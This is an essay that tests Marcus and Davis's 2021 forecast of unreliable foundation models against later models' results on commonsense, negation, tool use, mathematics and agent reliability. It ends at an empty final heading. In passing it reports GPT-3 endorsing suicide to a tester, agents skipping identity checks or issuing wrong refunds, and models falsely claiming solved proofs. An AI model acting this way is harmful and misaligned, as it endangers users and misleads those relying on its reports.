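# Marcus and Davis's 2021 forecast that foundation models would stay unreliable

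## The Stanford report and what Marcus and Davis predicted in reply

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, usually at large scale, that developers can adapt to many tasks. A group at Stanford University introduced the term in a long report in August 2021. The most prominent foundation models at the time were large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learn mainly by predicting text. The Stanford group believed that foundation models were changing how people build AI.

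A month later, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University disagreed in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021). They argued that the models skip the understanding that reliable intelligence needs, and that this inevitably produces untrustworthy systems. Most of the essay concerns the models of 2021, but some of its claims are broader and can now be checked against five years of newer models.

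Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science who also founded and runs an AI company, according to *Gary Marcus*, a profile on the website of Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Davis is a computer scientist who works on automated commonsense reasoning, which is roughly the attempt to put what everybody knows into a form a machine can reason with. Their 2019 book, *Rebooting AI*, has a subtitle about artificial intelligence "we can trust". Their reply to Stanford appeared in the online magazine The Gradient in September 2021, according to Davis's *Surveys and commentary*.

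### Pretraining, BERT and GPT-3

Pretraining is the first, general stage of a model's training, and it uses a very large body of data that nobody has had to label by hand. The training program hides words in the text and has the network predict them, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. After each batch of predictions, the program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the next predictions a little better. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained network further on labelled examples of a specific task, such as answering questions about a passage.

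Google's BERT brought this recipe into general use. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word fragments at random, blanked out most of those, and trained the network to restore the originals from the text on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters. For each new task, they added a single output layer and adjusted the whole network on that task's examples, which took at most an hour on one specialised Google processor. BERT set new records on eleven language tasks.

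GPT-3 made the second stage optional. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained a network of 175 billion parameters to predict the next fragment of text, over 300 billion fragments in all. To give it a task, a user simply writes the task down: an instruction, perhaps with ten to a hundred worked examples, followed by the new case. GPT-3 continues the text, and nothing inside the network changes. (Marcus and Davis describe GPT-3 as having a "database of 175 billion words". That is a slip, since 175 billion is the number of parameters, but their argument does not depend on it.)

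GPT-3's results were impressive but uneven. On one set of trivia questions it got 64% right from an instruction alone and 71% with examples, which beat systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. On another set, which Brown and colleagues thought required more detailed knowledge of Wikipedia, it got only 30% right even with examples. Both sides in 2021 were trying to interpret a model that could attempt nearly any task but whose results were hard to predict.

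### The report and the quarrel over its name

More than a hundred people wrote the Stanford report, which has 26 sections on subjects from robotics to law. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) announced a paradigm shift, which it summed up as emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that models show abilities nobody built in. GPT-3, for example, can pick up a task from a written prompt. Homogenization means that a great many applications are built on the same few models. Almost all of the best language systems by then were adaptations of BERT or a handful of models like it. Improvements and defects in a shared model therefore spread to all the systems built on it.

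In the report, Bommasani and colleagues are hopeful about what foundation models might come to do, and discuss surgical robots, legal briefing and help for teachers. They are much more guarded about the models they had, and say they "cannot characterize whether the foundation is trustworthy or not". In their online summary of the report, they add that the models are unfinished and that developers should generally not use them directly. They also do not expect the models to be a panacea for robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in training.

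Much of the first reaction concerned the name "foundation models". At a Stanford workshop on 23 and 24 August 2021, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, called the models castles in the air. Malik (2021) explained the remark in *Response on "Foundation Models"*. He liked the method of training large general models and then fine-tuning them, and his own group had pioneered a version of it for images. He thought language models were useful but doubted that they could serve as a template for all of AI research, because they learn language without perceiving or acting in the physical world.

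Others suspected that the term "foundation model" was a rebranding. Emerging Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) quotes Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who called it "an attempt at erasure". Google had fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper critical of large language models, and Whittaker pointed out that anyone who searched for the new term would not find that history. Percy Liang, who directed the new Stanford centre, told the same outlet that the word "foundation" did not imply praise. He said that a foundation is not the entire house and that these foundations were shaky.

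### From foundations to trust

Marcus and Davis also start from the word "foundation". In ordinary computing, the foundation is the hardware, the machine's architecture and the operating system. Someone writing a word processor can count on these to store and retrieve files "with essentially perfect reliability". Marcus and Davis think a foundation for AI should offer something similar. It should absorb new information and use it reliably, and reason reliably from one point to another. It should also be able to extract the meaning of a text, judge whether the text is valid, and explain what is going on in a video. They think the field is a long way from having any of this and see nothing "beyond mere hope" to suggest that foundation models can supply it.

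That is a very high standard. People do not reason as dependably as a file system works either, and Marcus and Davis never say what level of reliability short of perfection would be enough.

For evidence they offer a handful of failures by GPT-3, BERT and an image model, among them a harmless mixture of fruit juices that kills the drinker in GPT-3's version of the story. The choice of example suits one of the authors: Davis had published a journal article in 2008 on commonsense reasoning about pouring liquids. Then they set out what the Stanford group had, in their view, largely passed over, namely what a foundation for AI would have to contain. They list seven elements and call them indispensable:

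1. A cognitive model, now more often called a world model: a running record of people and things, their present state and their history.
2. A great deal of real-world knowledge in reusable form, so that "most people in Warsaw speak Polish" supports a guess about a particular man from Warsaw.
3. An ability to reason about how things relate to each other, beyond identifying them.
4. Compositionality, which means understanding a whole in terms of its parts.
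5. Common sense, built on a basic grasp of time, space and causality.
6. Reasoning from known facts to what follows from them: if a drink is non-toxic, drinking it is unlikely to kill you.
7. A capacity to represent human values and reason about them.

Marcus and Davis base their forecast on the claim that foundation models "largely try to shortcut all of the above steps", which they say inevitably produces systems that nobody can trust. They argue that such models can do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably, "precisely because they skirt the foundations that are actually required".

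Marcus and Davis argue only briefly that the models take a shortcut. Their main evidence is that the models make foolish mistakes, which they then use the shortcut to explain. The hypothesis is reasonable, but calling the outcome "inevitable" also requires the premise that neither more pretraining nor other training added afterwards could produce the seven elements or a working substitute for them. Marcus and Davis do not argue for that premise. They place the burden of proof on the other side, and complain that the Stanford researchers keep assuming the known weaknesses will go away without explaining how. The complaint has some force. In the legal passage Marcus and Davis quote, for instance, the researchers write only that legal reasoning "appears to be within the future realm of possibilities".

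The link between understanding and trust is less secure than the essay suggests, and Bommasani and colleagues had discussed it in their section on the philosophy of understanding. They write that people already trust machines to make car parts without asking whether the machines understand anything, although one might hold that a system's language can't be trusted unless the system understands it. Whether trust requires understanding also depends on what understanding is. On one view, it requires the right internal representations, which is close to what Marcus and Davis have in mind when they put a cognitive model first on their list. On another, it requires knowing what would make a sentence true. On a third, it only requires using language in the right way, whatever happens inside the system, so sufficiently dependable behaviour would count as understanding. Bommasani and colleagues concluded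 that scepticism about future models "may be premature". They found it far from obvious that foundation models alone could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason why they could not.

Marcus and Davis close with five concerns about the Stanford report:

- The name is misleading, because a pretrained model does not become a foundation when somebody relabels it.
- Too much of the report is "magical thinking", for instance about how models will learn to combine sight, sound and text.
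- It ignores what linguists, psychologists, software engineers and earlier machine-learning researchers already know.
- It does not acknowledge how modest the practical impact of these models had been outside a few language applications such as translation and web search.
- It promotes tunnel vision, because a university of Stanford's weight can draw attention away from every other line of research.

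Newer models can help settle only the fourth of these, because in explaining it Marcus and Davis make claims about what foundation models can do. The first three are complaints about how the report argues or what it leaves out, and the fifth is about research policy.

### Four claims

In much of the essay, Marcus and Davis assess the models of the time. They give no date by which anything must happen and no error rate that would count as trustworthy. They limit one of their harshest remarks, that the models are closer to parlor tricks than to genuine intelligence, to "their current incarnations". The forecast comes from a few phrases: the "inevitable result", the things the models could not do "even in principle", and the doubt whether the techniques "will suffice". It is fair to read these as a forecast, but doing so takes some interpretation, and a critic or an admirer can easily make the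 forecast more definite than it was.

Marcus and Davis did expect large pretrained models to figure prominently in AI in the near future and to play an important role in commercial AI "for some time to come". They called the results intriguing and thought the work worth pursuing. The models' enormous commercial success since then is therefore not evidence against their forecast.

What remains is four separate claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

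Marcus and Davis's central claim is that foundation models fail in erratic and unsystematic ways and will not become trustworthy by this route. The first half describes the models of 2021, and the second is the prediction. Average scores cannot test the prediction very well, because a model may answer most questions correctly and still fail without warning on an easy one, or answer the same question differently on a second try. The claim concerns reliability, meaning how dependably a system gives acceptable results across repeated tries, rewordings and changed conditions.

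Marcus and Davis also describe tasks that they consider beyond the models, such as matching specialised game-playing programs, or the everyday task of looking up a fact in a database and doing arithmetic with it. They see "no reason to think" that foundation models would be able to replicate the game-playing programs, even in principle, and they add "on their own" in brackets. If a language model does the arithmetic by calling a calculator, that is tool use, which means calling outside programs while answering. Whether it counts against the claim depends on how much weight one gives to the words in brackets. The claim about databases is narrower still, since Marcus and Davis say that the models have "no natural way" to connect to them.

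Marcus and Davis's third claim is that the models are unreliable because they lack the understanding that the seven elements would provide. This could be wrong even if the prediction about trust is right, since a system can be unreliable for other reasons, such as bad training data or a training method that rewards confident guesses. Models might also become dependable in practice without having anything that Marcus and Davis would recognise as a cognitive model. The forecast would then have failed because understanding turned out to be unnecessary, rather than because the models acquired it.

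The last claim is that it would be unwise to assume these techniques "will suffice for AI in general". This is the hardest of the four to refute, because there is no agreed definition of "AI in general" and any success that involves an added component is consistent with the claim. It is also quite modest, since one can accept it and still expect foundation models to provide most of what general AI needs.

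### Stanford's answer

Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who had led the writing of the report, answered their critics in October 2021 and agreed with some of the criticism. *Reflections on Foundation Models* says that a foundation is by definition something that builders put down first and that is "fundamentally unfinished" until they add to it. The centre had spent weeks on the name and held a formal tournament among the candidates, including "pluripotent model" and "polymodel". It chose "foundation" over "foundational" because the second word suggested that the models supply the fundamental principles of AI. Bommasani and Liang say they neither claim nor believe that foundation models alone are the foundation of AI. They describe a foundation model as one component of an AI system and repeat that it is shaky at present.

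The original report had already described what the other components might be. Bommasani and colleagues write that to turn a model into a product, developers may need additional modules, rules that restrict the output, filters for toxic language, and checks of the model's answers against relevant documents. On this view, the quality of GPT-3's raw output, where Marcus and Davis found their juice story, matters, but people weren't meant to rely on that output without these additions.

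Bommasani and Liang go further on reasoning. They borrow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. They suggest that foundation models may provide a very good System 1, which developers could combine with other methods that do the slow, deliberate reasoning. They name causal networks, probabilistic programs and formal systems, which impose a structure from above instead of letting it emerge from data. These methods often get stuck because there are too many possibilities to search through, and a foundation model could help by quickly proposing promising ones. A system that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs in this way is called neurosymbolic. They answer Malik's objection by saying that models can learn from images, video and sensor data as well as text, and that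 some already did.

This leaves little to argue about on two of the four claims. If nobody believes that a foundation model will suffice for AI in general, then Marcus and Davis were warning against a position that the report's lead authors disown, although the report's sweep made it easy to read that position into it. There is also little to dispute about what the models can do "on their own", because Stanford did not expect people to use them on their own. The two sides also partly agree on what a good foundation would look like. In their summary of the section on security, Bommasani and colleagues compare foundation models to operating systems, as Marcus and Davis do, and say that a secure layer on which developers could build reliable applications has yet to be achieved.

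The reply does not refute the claim about trust, because calling a model unfinished does not show that anyone can finish it. The Stanford report also warns that every adapted model inherits the defects of the one underneath. Filters and document checks may catch many of those defects, but neither side had the evidence in 2021 to say whether they catch enough, or whether further training can remove the defects at the source. The Stanford report treated these as questions for research, while Marcus and Davis thought they already knew how that research would turn out.

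The claim about the cause also survives, but the reply makes it harder to score. Marcus and Davis end by calling for a way to integrate statistics and machine learning with reasoning, knowledge, common sense and human values. Bommasani and Liang's System 1 and System 2 would partly do this. Both sides pictured deliberate reasoning as coming from outside the foundation model. Neither said what would follow if developers got it by training the same network further.

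## The errors and tasks the essay named, tried on later models

Marcus and Davis had first published their essay's juice example a year earlier, in MIT Technology Review in August 2020, with the results of 157 small tests of GPT-3's common sense. In the prompt, someone pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks fine, but the person has a cold and can't smell it, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "drink it. You are now dead." The sniffing and inspecting make grape juice sound like a poison, which probably helps explain the answer, but they would not mislead anyone who knows what grape juice is.

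### The grape juice, rerun

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave the same prompt to a newer version of GPT-3. This time the drinker only took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste. In *My Bet*, Alexander scored the newer version at 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that the 2020 version had failed. He also gave it nine prompts that Marcus had used against the older GPT-2, and counted between five and seven right answers. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers gave it all fifteen prompts, and it got every one right. Neither model called any other program.

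Davis and Marcus answered Alexander by rerunning their whole collection, including the prompts that GPT-3 had got right the first time, and the improvement nearly vanished. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in the 157 tests of 2020, and 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers in 80 tests of the newer version. The success rate rose from 45% to 50%. Davis and Marcus agreed that the answers had become much less bizarre, but they also found that some had got worse. In 2020 GPT-3 could work out how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

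The juice prompt was rated "flawed" in this round, because GPT-3 wrote that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine. When a teaspoon of bleach replaced the grape juice, GPT-3 sensibly had the drinker spit it out. When the replacement was a teaspoon of suntan lotion, GPT-3 wrote that the lotion had no effect on the juice, which "still smells and tastes the same". A model can evidently answer the famous version correctly and still be wrong about what is safe to drink.

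Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tested only past failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. The objection is sound, and chance makes the problem worse because GPT-3's answers vary from run to run. If a system gets about half its answers right more or less at random, rerunning only the failures will produce many successes even if the system hasn't changed.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, added that companies keep their training data secret, so a published prompt may have ended up in it, perhaps with a corrected answer. Alexander had anticipated this for the GPT-2 prompts, so he tried a similar example alongside each one and found no sign of cheating. Publication also may not help a model much, since the articles mostly reproduced the wrong answers, although they sometimes explained the right ones. These points seem a fair defence of the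 2022 tests, but people have now discussed the juice prompt in public for six years, so a correct answer to it is very weak evidence.

### The bet that Alexander declined

In the same reply, Marcus offered Alexander a bet about GPT-4, which did not yet exist. He bet that if it had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 and more data, he and Davis could find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of using it. He said it might make fewer absolute howlers, and it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make it fail, but he would be very surprised if it were reliable.

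Alexander turned the bet down because he expected to lose it. He had claimed only that the next model would fix most of the errors people were laughing at, and he didn't think Marcus really disputed that. Alexander disputed the inference from today's errors to a permanent limit. He put the questions Marcus had asked GPT to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. Nobody concludes from a five-year-old's mistakes that the child lacks an essential part of the brain. Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, as shown, for instance, by beating a ten-year-old on questions of this kind.

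Marcus (2022), in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, made the prediction more precise that December, saying that GPT-4 would solve many of the individual items from earlier tests but still make mistakes, particularly in longer scenarios. That is roughly what happened. In the summer of 2023, Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked GPT-4 about two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. GPT-4 replied that this was impossible, although the lake is about 300 miles long. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, found many such errors, so Marcus would very probably have won his bet. He later reissued the predictions nearly word for word with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4", and in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* he remarked that he had been exactly right the first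 time.

Marcus and Alexander also had this argument about AI-generated images. Alexander had bet a reader named Vitor that image generators would handle a particular set of prompts by June 2025, and they did. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but said it proved little, because developers can train a model on any prompt that is known in advance. Within an hour he had half a dozen new failures from GPT-4o, the model Alexander had used. He asked for a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and two other figures, and all four attempts were wrong. He predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, which improves on the 2021 essay's prediction by giving a date.

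### Models that ignore "not"

Some of the essay's errors have persisted in later models, unlike the juice error. Marcus and Davis wrote that BERT had no understanding of the word "not", citing the linguist Allyson Ettinger. Her test in *What BERT is not* (2019) includes the pair "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ...". BERT filled in "bird" both times. The test is adapted from a 1983 experiment on people, whose initial brain responses also favoured "bird" in both sentences. People quickly correct for the "not", and the question is whether newer models do too.

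Later models often give the same answer to a question and its negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built about 105,000 pairs of questions that differ only in a "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted how often a model that had answered the plain question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" when asked for something that is not the capital of Spain. Across eight models this happened in 37% to 71% of cases. The rate was about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the part of the test that uses unfinished sentences very like Ettinger's, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the rates for these two models were 49% and 56%.

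Some of these repetitions may be less foolish than they look. Hardly anyone asks in earnest what is not the capital of Spain, and a model that has learned from ordinary conversation may treat the "not" as a slip. Models can certainly handle the word when a prompt makes clear that it matters. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, gave models sets of rules along these lines:

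- a is true if b is true
- b is true if c is not
- c is true if d is not
- d is true if b is not

If b is true, then c must be false, so d is true, so b is false. Assuming b is false also leads to a contradiction, so there is no consistent account of the facts. Logicians have several conventions for such circular rules. Under one, a is undefined. Under another, the answer is no, because there is no consistent account in which a is true. Under a third, the answer is yes, because a counts as true in every consistent account when there are none. Under a fourth, the computation never ends. When told which convention to follow, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 480 questions in the main test correctly without running the rules through a logic program. The best of the smaller open models that Bao and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the convention.

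Claude Sonnet 5 made no errors on a task that most people would fail, but was wrong two times in five on one that a child could do. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models have no grasp of "not" at all. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found parts that process negation correctly. Parts later in the network override them with a simple shortcut, and when the researchers disabled those later parts, accuracy rose considerably.

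The failure matters more when the "not" is part of a prohibition. Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed forbidden actions 77% of the time when the ban was phrased as a simple negation, according to the review of earlier work in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026).

### The labelled apple and the suicidal user

The essay also mentions an image model that identified an apple as an iPod because a paper label on it read "iPod". Marcus's 2025 experiments bear on this error only indirectly, because he mostly asked GPT-4o to draw things. But he also asked it to check its own drawings, and it misread them. A general model in mid-2025 could therefore still be wrong about what an image plainly showed, even if it no longer mistook the labelled apple for an iPod.

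The most alarming example in the essay came from Nabla, a company that had tried GPT-3 as a source of medical advice. A tester posing as a patient asked whether to commit suicide, and GPT-3 answered that it thought so. Repeating that exchange with a current model would provide almost no evidence about its safety, because developers have every reason to train against this reply. Safety for a person in danger depends on how the model behaves over thousands of differently worded and much longer conversations. Marcus expected in December 2022 that GPT-4 would either resist medical questions or occasionally produce plausible and dangerous nonsense. Checking whether it occasionally does so requires measuring the rate over many conversations.

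### 1256 rupees in Danish kroner

Marcus and Davis wrote that it was not obvious how to get a foundation model to answer "How much is 1256 Indian rupees in Danish Krone?" An assistant such as Siri looks up the exchange rate in a database and multiplies. A language model on its own can at best reproduce an out-of-date rate from its training data.

With tool use, it goes like this:

1. The developer's software gives the model a written description of the available tools, for instance a currency service and a calculator, and of how to request them.
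2. The user asks the question. Instead of an answer, the model writes a request for the rate from rupees to kroner.
3. The software recognises the request, queries the currency service and adds the result to the text that the model is reading. Suppose the rate is 0.08 kroner to the rupee.
4. The model writes a second request, asking the calculator for 1256 × 0.08.
5. The software adds the result, 100.48, and the model writes its reply to the user.

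These are Siri's steps, except that the model chooses them and no programmer has to foresee the question. Marcus and Davis found no "natural way" for the models to reach a database, but text turned out to be one, and the models were already good at producing it. The qualification "on their own" doesn't make this part of the essay correct, because it belongs to a sentence about games, and the complaint about databases was that nobody could see how to connect the models to them at all.

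OpenAI connected GPT-4 to outside tools before the model could use them reliably. In December 2022, Marcus predicted that nobody would be able to hook GPT-4 up to a database "with predictable results". OpenAI announced plug-ins for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Davis and Aaronson tested two of them that summer. Wolfram Alpha combines a mathematics engine with scientific databases, and Code Interpreter lets the model write and run programs. Both helped a great deal, but GPT-4 often couldn't phrase a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha would accept, did calculations itself that it should have passed on, and only sometimes caught absurd results. In one test, the problem was to find the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega, which is 5.6 degrees. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha gave about 0.005. With Code Interpreter, it answered that the angle depends on the time of year because Vega orbits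 the Sun, which is false.

Marcus was right that the results were unpredictable in 2023. OpenAI later made tool use part of training, and in April 2025 it described its models o3 and o4-mini as "trained to reason about when and how to use tools".

### From arithmetic to research mathematics

"Lousy at arithmetic" was a fair description of foundation models in 2021. Davis has since tested their mathematics with problems he largely writes himself. His results are useful evidence because he co-wrote the forecast and is looking for the models' mistakes. He and Aaronson used 105 problems in 2023. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (2024), Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows how many each system got completely right.

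| Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha, 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numerical, with arbitrary details | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 53 needing no calculation | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| 20 numerical, of more natural interest | 13 | 12 | 18 |
| All 105 | 47 | 53 | 90 |

OpenAI had dropped the plug-ins by then, so the gain did not come from Wolfram Alpha. The problems had been online for a year, and Davis said they might have contaminated the training data but doubted that this played a large part. Most of the remaining errors involved space. When asked what an astronaut on the far side of the Moon sees during an eclipse, o1-preview gave the same answers as for an astronaut on the near side, even though the Moon would be in the way.

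In June 2025 Davis tried again with 20 mathematics problems, mostly new. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) scored o4-mini at about 83% with the web-search option on and 65% with it off. The model showed signs of searching on only one problem, which it got wrong, so it is unclear what the option did. Davis called himself "a notorious AI-skeptic who did his level best" to confuse the models, and concluded that it would now be laborious to assemble a large collection of elementary mathematics problems like these that the best model gets wrong. Three years earlier, Marcus had been ready to bet that he and Davis could find lots of failures in a day.

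One problem went unsolved in all three rounds, from 2023 to 2025. The task was to find when a satellite that was directly above a point at 40 degrees north would next cross the plane containing that circle of latitude. A satellite high above the 40th parallel is well north of that plane, but every system Davis tried missed the distinction.

Professional mathematicians have since written tests for language models. Forty-nine of them met in Leipzig to compile 100 high-level problems for current models, and only two remained unsolved, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Large Language Models Solve High-Level Math Problems* (2026). Also in June 2026, a group called First Proof set ten problems from research, with human solutions of up to eight pages. It tested ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three systems from university teams, which had built software around a model to organise its work on mathematics.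 The systems had 24 hours, Harvard FAS reported, and the organisers ran every query themselves. At least one system solved six or seven of the ten essentially correctly.

Even allowing for the special software, this is far from being lousy at arithmetic. But Scientific American also reported "copious amounts of garbage" among the First Proof answers, which expert graders had to sort from the good ones. Davis and Marcus had made the same complaint in April 2025, in *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*. False claims to have solved a problem bothered them more than unsolved problems did, and they wanted a model that would say "I give up".

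### Quizzes, Go and poker

Marcus and Davis doubted that foundation models could "(on their own)" match the Go program AlphaGo, its successor AlphaZero, the poker program Libratus, or Watson, which won the television quiz Jeopardy!

Machines have got better at quizzes since Watson. In 2019 four Jeopardy! champions beat a University of Maryland system called QANTA by 190 points to 160 at quizbowl, a game in which players may interrupt a long question as soon as they think they know the answer. Carroll (2026) reports in *Can AI and People Play Nice?* that QANTA now answers 70% of a recent set of questions correctly, compared with about 55% for people. But QANTA is overconfident, and people scored higher when researchers took into account how well each side's confidence matched its accuracy.

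QANTA is weak evidence against the essay, though, because its makers have spent nearly 15 years building it to answer this kind of question. That makes it closer to Watson than to a general model working alone. GPT-3's 2020 trivia score is in some ways a better counterexample, and it was available when Marcus and Davis wrote.

A quiz mostly rewards knowledge, which pretraining supplies in bulk, but Go and poker are different. AlphaGo searched through possible continuations of the game, and Libratus had an even more specialised design for betting with hidden cards. A language model that plays Go alone has to produce each move as it would produce the next piece of text, with whatever looking ahead it can do in writing. If it calls a Go program instead, it will play superbly, but that won't count against the essay's claim, because the Go program is choosing the moves. A model that writes its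 own Go program and then consults it is harder to classify. It has had no help from a specialist, yet its winning moves come from the kind of search that Marcus and Davis said a foundation model lacks. It is unclear from their three words in brackets whether this case would count against their claim.

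## How reliable large models have become

Davis gave o1-preview a score of 90 out of 105, but that doesn't show whether the model would get the same 90 problems right on a second try, or how many of them it would get wrong if they were reworded.

### What a 90% success rate can hide

If a model has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at a task and each try is independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, because the chance of eight failures in a row is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. The chance that all eight tries succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A mathematician who can check eight attempted proofs needs only one good one, but an airline whose software handles eight refunds in a morning needs all eight to be right.

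Another model might always succeed on nine tasks and always fail on a tenth. It would also average 90%, but its users could find out which task it fails and stop giving it that one.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure called outcome consistency that separates these two models. They run each task several times, work out p, the share of runs that succeed, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². The model with the independent tries scores 0.64 and the other scores 1.

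| Chance of success on each try | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 43% | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 92% | 0.96 |

This measure is easy to misread, because a model that fails every time also scores 1. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) reports a case of consistent error on eye charts where every symbol pointed the same way. Gemini, in its fast mode, gave all the symbols on a chart the same direction 96% of the time but was right only 43% of the time.

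The score can also fall when a model improves. A model whose success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50% drops from 0.64 to 0, though its users are surely better off. The score also comes out too high when there are only a few runs. Over five runs, a model with an even chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks turn out mostly right or mostly wrong by luck.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

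Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps by using tools and acting on the results. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The group dropped the other 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

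They ran every task five times and measured four properties:

- Consistency is whether the result, the agent's actions and the cost stay the same from run to run.
- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up under changed conditions. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each task with the help of GPT-4o, made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of the data.
- Predictability is whether the agent's confidence, which it rates from 0 to 100 after each task, matches its success.
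- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules, for example by skipping an identity check, and how much harm this could do.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Over 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models. Agents often failed tasks they had solved in other attempts, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can approach a problem in more ways. Agents handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but several did markedly worse on GAIA when the request was rephrased.

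Calibration improved noticeably. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, but if it reports 80% for every answer, its user still can't tell which ones to check. On τ-bench, newer models got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, but on GAIA they mostly did not.

The newest models also broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common remaining violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave these safety results out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. That seems right, but it means the score omits one of the areas with the most progress.

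The headline could also be true of agents that fail much less often than their predecessors, because the reliability score is meant to be independent of accuracy. The score mostly measures how hard the remaining failures are to predict. That is close to what Marcus and Davis meant by "erratic", and two years of better models did little to change it on GAIA.

The exact numbers warrant some caution. The researchers used only 26 airline tasks and one software setup for each benchmark, and they had another language model judge rule-breaking. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more reliable than they are in use. The most recent models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the best. Princeton's *Agent*, the results page for GPT-5.5, lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on one benchmark, where the model got 62.8% of the tasks right, and 0.89 on the other,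 where it got 79.5% right.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

Google researchers have since tested newer models on much simpler tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that have different wording, objects or layout.

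The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, which Faisal identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, and the weakest model in the main comparison scored 18.6%. The top five each answered correctly at least once in every family, so their failures evidently came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

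The 85.8% figure understates how well good models handle easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four tries, which excluded all the easy questions that those models reliably got right. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. Selection skewed Alexander's retest of GPT-3 too, but in the opposite direction.

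Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. The weakness in vision doesn't seem to come from how the questions were selected. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on the 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), which were chosen for being easy for people, regardless of how models did on them.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

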